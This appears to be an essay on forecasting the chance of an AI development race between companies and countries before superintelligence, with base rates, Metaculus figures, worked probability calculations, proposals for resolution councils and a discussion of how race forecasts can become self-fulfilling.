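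Branwen considers four options for the winner. It could sabotage Chinese AI with massive hacking, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, buy China off by sharing the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrived. He doubts that any government would carry out the drastic options. He compares them to the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of bombing Moscow before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, which might have kept the American monopoly but was never going to happen. Asking the AGIs for a plan wouldn't help if the winner would refuse to carry out any plan that would work.

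In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that the first people to build a sufficiently powerful AI would need to use it for a "pivotal act" that stopped anyone else from building one that destroyed the world. His usual example was using tiny robots to burn all the GPUs. He didn't recommend this, and used it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take. Altman's version relies on money instead of robots.

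Aschenbrenner argued that America would use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that America would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable harm. Aschenbrenner also assumed that the US government would care about safety once it had won, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

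A more modest plan might meet Branwen's challenge. The winner could use its one-year lead to repair the world's software, prepare defences against engineered diseases and give its safety methods to everyone, including China. It would only have to make it less dangerous for its rivals to build AGI, not stop them. Whether a year is enough depends on how quickly people can put new defences in place, but two months almost certainly isn't enough. The plan also gives the winner less than most people who talk about winning seem to want.

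### Why decisive strategic advantage divides people

A recurring question in these arguments is whether a lead in AI could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. To gain that advantage over a nuclear power, the project would have to destroy the country's weapons before they could be fired, stop them in flight, or somehow gain control of the people who give the orders.

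James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks AGI couldn't reliably do the first two. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every missile and submarine on the first attempt, without having rehearsed under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with an enormous economic lead therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon is more worried that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and turn societies against themselves.

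Rendall and colleagues don't find this fully reassuring. They say people guessing at a superintelligence's abilities are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't show that a decisive advantage is likely, and Fearon's argument is strong for systems that are only somewhat better than people. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may still attack. He suggests that a country can discourage such an attack by protecting its AI facilities, threatening to retaliate, or offering openness and shared technology.

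People who think a decisive advantage is impossible have little reason to pull far ahead. In their view, the winner can't stop its rivals from catching up and losing isn't fatal, so a country can give up some of its lead for safety. They also have less reason to fear that a single merged project would rule the world, though it could still abuse its power at home.

People who think a lead of a few months would be decisive have a much stronger reason to want to be first than people who doubt it. But on their view, a rival has just as strong a reason to steal the leader's model or attack before the lead becomes decisive, and a single company or government that won the race would hold absolute power. They should therefore find an international merger more attractive than the doubters do, however hard it is to arrange.

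The case for racing is strongest when a lead is valuable enough to be worth the danger but not so valuable that the rival would fight to prevent it. A leader might also hope that its rival won't realise what is at stake until too late, but it would then have to work in secret, without the outside evaluators who could tell whether its AI was safe.

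## Estimating the probability of a race and settling the answer

On the most useful reading of the 2020 question, the leading AI companies were in a race in December 2026. But the question is about the date two years before superintelligence, which nobody knows. A forecaster has to estimate the probability that close rivals will be competing then. One way is to start with a base rate, meaning how often something similar has happened before, and adjust it for what is different this time.

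### How long the second country took

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military reasons or prestige, and roughly estimates how long the slower country took to match the faster one.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
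| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The lag was under two years in three of the six cases, a base rate of 50%. The fusion bomb's lag depends on which Soviet test counts. Bostrom gives 36 months, counting to 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb that got most of its power from fusion. If its 1953 test of a bomb with some fusion reactions counts, the lag was about nine months and the base rate is 67%.

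Six cases are too few to support a precise figure. Even if they were independent, three out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. But the three short lags all come from rocketry and the three long ones all involve warheads, so the table contains closer to two independent observations than six.

So far AI has been more like the rockets. A company can buy access to a rival's new model on the day of release to test what it can do, and it can hire people who helped build it, whereas nobody could buy a hydrogen bomb to see how it worked. But this is true only while developers release their best models, and a few years of secrecy could make AI more like the warheads.

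The Cold War also had only two serious contestants, whereas at least twelve AI companies are now within two years of the leader. If each follower independently had an even chance of staying that close, the chance that at least one would do so would be 75% with two followers and 97% with five. But the real chances are probably lower, because something that held back one follower, such as the leader no longer publishing its research, would probably hold back the others too. Bostrom likewise expected extra competitors to shrink the leader's advantage only slowly.

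Today's measured gaps are weeks among the leading companies and months between the United States and China, and they are much better evidence than this history. The table is still a useful warning, because in half the cases a superpower that badly wanted a weapon took three years or more to copy it.

### What forecasters already expect

Several questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and are scored for accuracy, cover parts of the problem. In October 2026, the median forecasts were that the first "weakly general" AI would arrive in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months later. Adding the two medians gives January 2030, which puts the reference date in January 2028, thirteen months from now. An agreement that took effect in 2029 would then be too late to change the answer. Adding medians is crude, though, and the forecasters are very unsure about the time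 between the two events, with a range of about eight months to nearly ten years.

The same forecasters gave an 87% chance that a for-profit company will develop the first AGI and an 11% chance that a government project will. Their median date for a national programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon landings was February 2028. These forecasts are consistent if such a programme would mostly pay companies to do the work, or would start too late to develop AGI first. Either way, they are a reason to count companies rather than countries.

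The chance of an agreement is harder to estimate. As of October 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* question set gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25% by 2035. On a nearly identical question about *signing* such a treaty, they gave 26% and 40%. Some of the difference may be real, since countries sign treaties that they never ratify, but it could also be chance, since only 22 people answered one question and 26 the other. Both questions would also count a treaty that only monitored AI development and didn't slow it down.

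The race happens in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo and Alexander. An American company automates most of its own research by mid-2027, an arms race with China intensifies, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The reference date in this scenario is the end of 2025. Until then, Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, well within the two-year limit.

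The chance of an AI arms race can be high even if the chance of the whole AI 2027 scenario is tiny, because the race is only one of the scenario's many details. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific possibilities is valuable even if each is unlikely.

The *AI 2027* scenario is more useful for thinking about timing. It came out in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence about 33 months later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that real events had been moving about 65% as fast as events in the scenario. At that pace, reaching superintelligence would take about 51 months, until the middle of 2029.

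Kokotajlo also moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI counts as an automated coder when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Both made these forecasts in April 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei reported from that summer, so they might choose earlier dates now.

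### A worked example

A forecaster can combine all this in a short calculation. The inputs here are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

We first assume a 98% chance that at least two projects are within two years of each other on the reference date. The remaining 2% is the chance that one project is more than two years ahead of all the others, perhaps because its AI sped up its own research in secret.

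Next comes the chance of an agreement that ends the race. It has to be in force on the reference date, and it has to slow the projects down or let them use each other's systems. It must also cover every pair of projects, since one competing pair is enough for a race. Let the chance that all the American companies are under such an agreement be 0.25, whether it is a law, a pact or a merger. If they are, let the chance that the Chinese companies and everyone else have joined be 0.4. Then

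chance of a complete agreement = 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10

The 0.4 is the chance of China joining given that the Americans have already bound themselves, which should be higher than its chance of joining otherwise. The 16% from Metaculus is for both countries together, so it is comparable to the product, 0.10, not to the 0.4. The product is a little lower than 16%, which seems reasonable because a treaty could satisfy the Metaculus question without slowing anyone.

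The chance of a race is then

0.98 × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.88

This assumes that the reference date is still to come. If superintelligence arrives before December 2028, the reference date has already passed, and nothing that companies or governments do now can change the answer. Suppose the forecaster gives this a probability of 30%. By the middle reading of "collaborating" there was a race in the recent past, so those cases all count as yes:

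0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.88 ≈ 0.92

The 30% estimate is debatable, but the two Metaculus timing forecasts imply a similar probability, roughly 25%. This calculation treats the forecasts as independent and assumes that their ranges cover the middle half of what forecasters expect.

Weighting different futures in this way takes some effort. *AI safety forecasting questions* describes a simpler method for other questions about AI: imagining the median future and forecasting only that. But each forecaster imagines a different median, so they answer slightly different questions. Here the simpler method would also hide that nearly a third of the probability no longer depends on anyone's decisions.

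### How far the answer moves

Changing one input at a time has little effect on the estimate. If the chance of a complete agreement doubles to 0.20, the estimate falls from 0.92 to 0.85. If the chance of superintelligence before December 2028 is only 10%, the estimate falls to 0.89.

The Cold War record also has little effect. If today's gaps alone would make a close pair certain, and the record alone would make it 50% likely, then an input of 0.98 gives the record a weight of 4%. Someone who thinks the record deserves a weight of 10% would use 0.95 instead, which changes the final answer to 0.90.

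Changing the question to cover only American companies has a larger effect. These companies would not need China's cooperation to end the race, so the chance of a sufficient agreement rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the overall answer drops to 0.81.

Requiring a narrower gap between companies lowers the probability of a race further. I assume a 0.80 chance that two leading companies are within three months of each other. On Epoch AI's index of released models, GPT-4's nearest rival was more than three months behind for about eight of the 45 months since GPT-4's release, or nearly a fifth of the time. This is a rough guide, because a company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models.

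The three-month rule also makes a sufficient agreement easier to reach, because fewer pairs of companies are close enough to count. Suppose there is an even chance that at least one of those pairs includes a Chinese company. If so, the agreement has to include China, and the probability of reaching it is 0.10. If not, an American agreement is enough, and the probability rises to 0.25. The overall probability of a sufficient agreement is the average of the two, 0.175.

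| Version of the question | Chance of a close pair | Chance that an agreement covers every close pair | Race, if the reference date is still to come | Race overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers, two-year gap | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| American companies only, two-year gap | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| All developers, three-month gap | 0.80 | 0.175 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| American companies only, three-month gap | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

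Counting countries instead of companies has the largest effect, because China's government may not be racing. If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that judges would call the United States and China competitors, now and later, the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.46. Two forecasters who agree on the facts and the risks could therefore differ by 46 percentage points because one reads "companies/projects/countries" as companies and the other reads it as countries.

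The calculation also works backwards. Someone who instinctively puts the chance of a race at 70% has to believe, if the other inputs stay the same, that a complete worldwide agreement is 42% likely. That person could be right, but should be able to say which agreement they expect. One reader of the 2020 questions gave good advice for such conflicts: adjust all the answers until they fit together and each still seems believable. Changing only the last answer treats the earlier ones as more reliable just because they came first.

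### A question that is too easy

An answer of 0.92 suggests that the 2020 question is not a very good way to distinguish informed forecasters from uninformed ones. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0, so lower scores are better. If the answer is yes, someone who said 92% scores 0.0064 and someone who said 98% scores 0.0004. Both scores are excellent, and someone who knew only that technology companies compete could get one.

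The two-year window causes most of this, because all the measured gaps are well within it. A stricter window would help, but any single cutoff loses information by grouping together gaps of different lengths, such as 20 days and 80 days.

Graded questions keep that information. Forecasters can give a range for how many days the second company will be behind the leader, rather than say whether the two will be within three months of each other. They can also estimate how many companies will be within six months of the leader, and which step each leading pair will have reached on the collaboration scale. Readers can then apply their own definition of a race. A person who worries about skipped tests might look only at the days between the two leaders, while a diplomat might look only at the step reached by American and Chinese developers.

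How much people talk about a race is a poor substitute for these measurements. Metaculus' *Will there be discussion in mainstream media about an AI arms race* (2023) asked in June 2023 about discussion in March 2025. The answer was yes, and the 86 forecasters had put the chance at 75%. Such questions are attractive because they are easy to settle. But press coverage is evidence about what people fear, not about how close the rivals are, and it could stop during a real race between secretive governments.

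### Evidence that turns up late or never

Some of the facts that decide the question may be secret on the reference date. Academic researchers published two of the most important ideas in modern cryptography in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers working for the British government were later revealed to have known both since the early 1970s. A judge in 1978 who looked only at published work would have named the wrong leader and missed a lead of several years. Bostrom, who gives this example, thinks mathematical inventions may be a better analogy for AI than bombs are, because they need no new physical infrastructure.

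Secrecy can also make people see a race that isn't there. In 1959, a panel of American experts would probably have been very confident that the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to build missiles, but *Are you really in a race?* dates the Soviet decision against a build-up to 1958.

For AI, the equivalent secrets are internal models and private agreements. Judges could settle the question provisionally and reopen it after a fixed period, say five years, when companies have less reason to hide old results. Someone would need to preserve the evidence until then. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could deposit sealed records of each internal model's test results and completion date for the judges to open later. None of the leading companies has promised this, but it is less demanding than publishing the results immediately, which might help their rivals.

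A more awkward problem is that the question can be settled only if people survive to settle it. In the same October 2026 forecasts, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, and nobody would be around to mark that forecast wrong. The race question has a milder version of this problem. Suppose a race has a 90% chance of happening, and that the risk of extinction is 30% with a race and 10% without one. Among the futures in which someone is left to check, the share with a race is

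(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 87.5%

A forecaster who cares only about their score would therefore report 87.5% while believing 90%. The distortion is small with these numbers, but it grows with the danger of racing, so long-range scores may not reliably reward honest answers. Questions that close within a year or two avoid most of this distortion.

### Who decides

Even with all the evidence, people will disagree about "collaborating". Consider a version of the question limited to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On the middle reading they are racing, and the probability is the 0.81 calculated for American companies. On the loose reading, under which signing the White House Accord is enough, they aren't racing now and probably won't be later. If there is a 20% chance that the judges choose the loose reading, the forecast falls to about

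0.8 × 0.81 ≈ 0.65

Doubling the chance of an American agreement would have about the same effect, so forecasters would spend as much effort guessing how someone will interpret a word as forecasting AI policy.

*AI safety forecasting questions* proposes a "resolution council", a group of people who use their judgement to settle questions that no published source can settle, and uses it for several quantities. According to the list, Metaculus expects explicit and rigorous questions, while the prediction market Manifold is far more relaxed, so a question that needs judgement may be accepted on Manifold but not on Metaculus. The list describes the line between questions fit for a tournament and questions that can't be settled as "fairly arbitrary".

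A council should give its verdict on the race question every December instead of waiting for superintelligence. When superintelligence arrives, the question can be settled by looking up the verdict closest to two years before. The council needs no advance knowledge of that reference date, which nobody can recognise when it comes. Yearly verdicts also stop judges from changing their assessment in hindsight, because they commit to it before they know whether the outcome was good.

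The council could publish its rulings on a few invented cases before anyone makes a forecast. Good test cases would be two close rivals under a binding speed limit and two rivals that share only safety research. If nine judges split five to four on those cases, the organisers should rewrite the definition. If the judges split only occasionally, the organisers could settle the question at the share who vote yes. A vote of seven to two would then count as 78%, and a forecaster who said 80% would score well.

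The choice of judges matters as much as the procedure. People who work for AI companies or own their shares shouldn't judge them, although they often know the most. A panel of Americans might assume that China is racing, and a panel of Chinese officials would probably deny it, so the panel needs experts from both countries. Even then, forecasters will be predicting the panel's opinion rather than the truth. A platform can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by publishing the judges' reasons every year.

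### Indicators with dates

A yearly verdict is much more informative if people also record what should change it. Some of the useful dates are already fixed.

| Date | What to record | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Whether all six signatories of the White House Accord have engaged an outside auditor | Weakly, the chance of an American agreement |
| Mid-February 2027 | Whether the White House task force has proposed a limit on speed, or a power for auditors to delay a model | Strongly, the chance of an American agreement |
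| Every June and December | Median lag, over the previous six months, of the second company and of the best Chinese one | The gap |
| Every June and December | The step on the collaboration scale that each leading pair has reached | Conduct |
| Every June and December | The longest delay that outsiders confirm a company accepted because of an agreement | Whether any agreement slows anyone |

A forecaster should decide in advance how much each result would matter. Take the task force, whose 120-day working period ends in February. Suppose it would propose a binding limit with a probability of 40% if an American agreement is on its way, and 10% if it isn't. If it does propose one, the chance of an American agreement rises from 25% to

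(0.25 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 57%

If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 18%. For American companies alone, the probability of a race then falls from 0.81 to 0.59 with a proposal, or rises to 0.86 without one. For all developers it changes much less, falling from 0.92 to 0.83 with a proposal or rising to 0.94 without one, since China would still have to join.

By contrast, the forecast should barely change if all six companies sign their contracts with auditors by the end of December, because they have already agreed to that deadline and signing doesn't slow them down. It would be more informative if a company missed the deadline without an excuse, because a company that won't sign a contract on time is unlikely to accept a speed limit.

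### Forecasts that help to cause a race

Forecasting an AI race can encourage one. According to the EA Forum, public leaders and intellectuals who describe AI as a winner-take-all contest may hinder cooperation and make conflict worse. The forum cites Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which covers the risks of race rhetoric.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a race has a 40% chance of happening if everyone thinks it impossible, and that each percentage point of publicly forecast probability adds half a point to the real one. A forecaster who announces 50% makes the true chance 65%. Having noticed this, the forecaster announces 65%, which raises it to 72.5%. The process settles at 80%, where the forecast is exactly right:

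40% + 0.5 × 80% = 80%

The forecaster now has an excellent record, but the forecasts have doubled the chance of a race. A forecast can therefore be accurate and still do harm.

The half point is invented, and a median on a forecasting website surely has a smaller effect than that. Essays by well-connected people could have a larger effect. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts a race to AGI and says that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." A reader who believes the prediction has a reason to join the race.

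Warnings can also discourage a race. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the pressure to race because they wanted governments to help end it. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Keeping forecasts secret would leave governments with the essays but no numbers to check them against.

Forecasters can publish conditional probabilities beside the headline figure. In the worked example, if the reference date is still to come, the chance of a race among all developers is 98% without an American agreement and about 59% (0.98 × 0.6) with one. A government that hears only "92%" may conclude that the race is coming anyway and that it should hurry. The conditional figures come from the same inputs, but they show the government how much its own decision could change the outcome, and that most of the remaining risk would depend on whether China joined.
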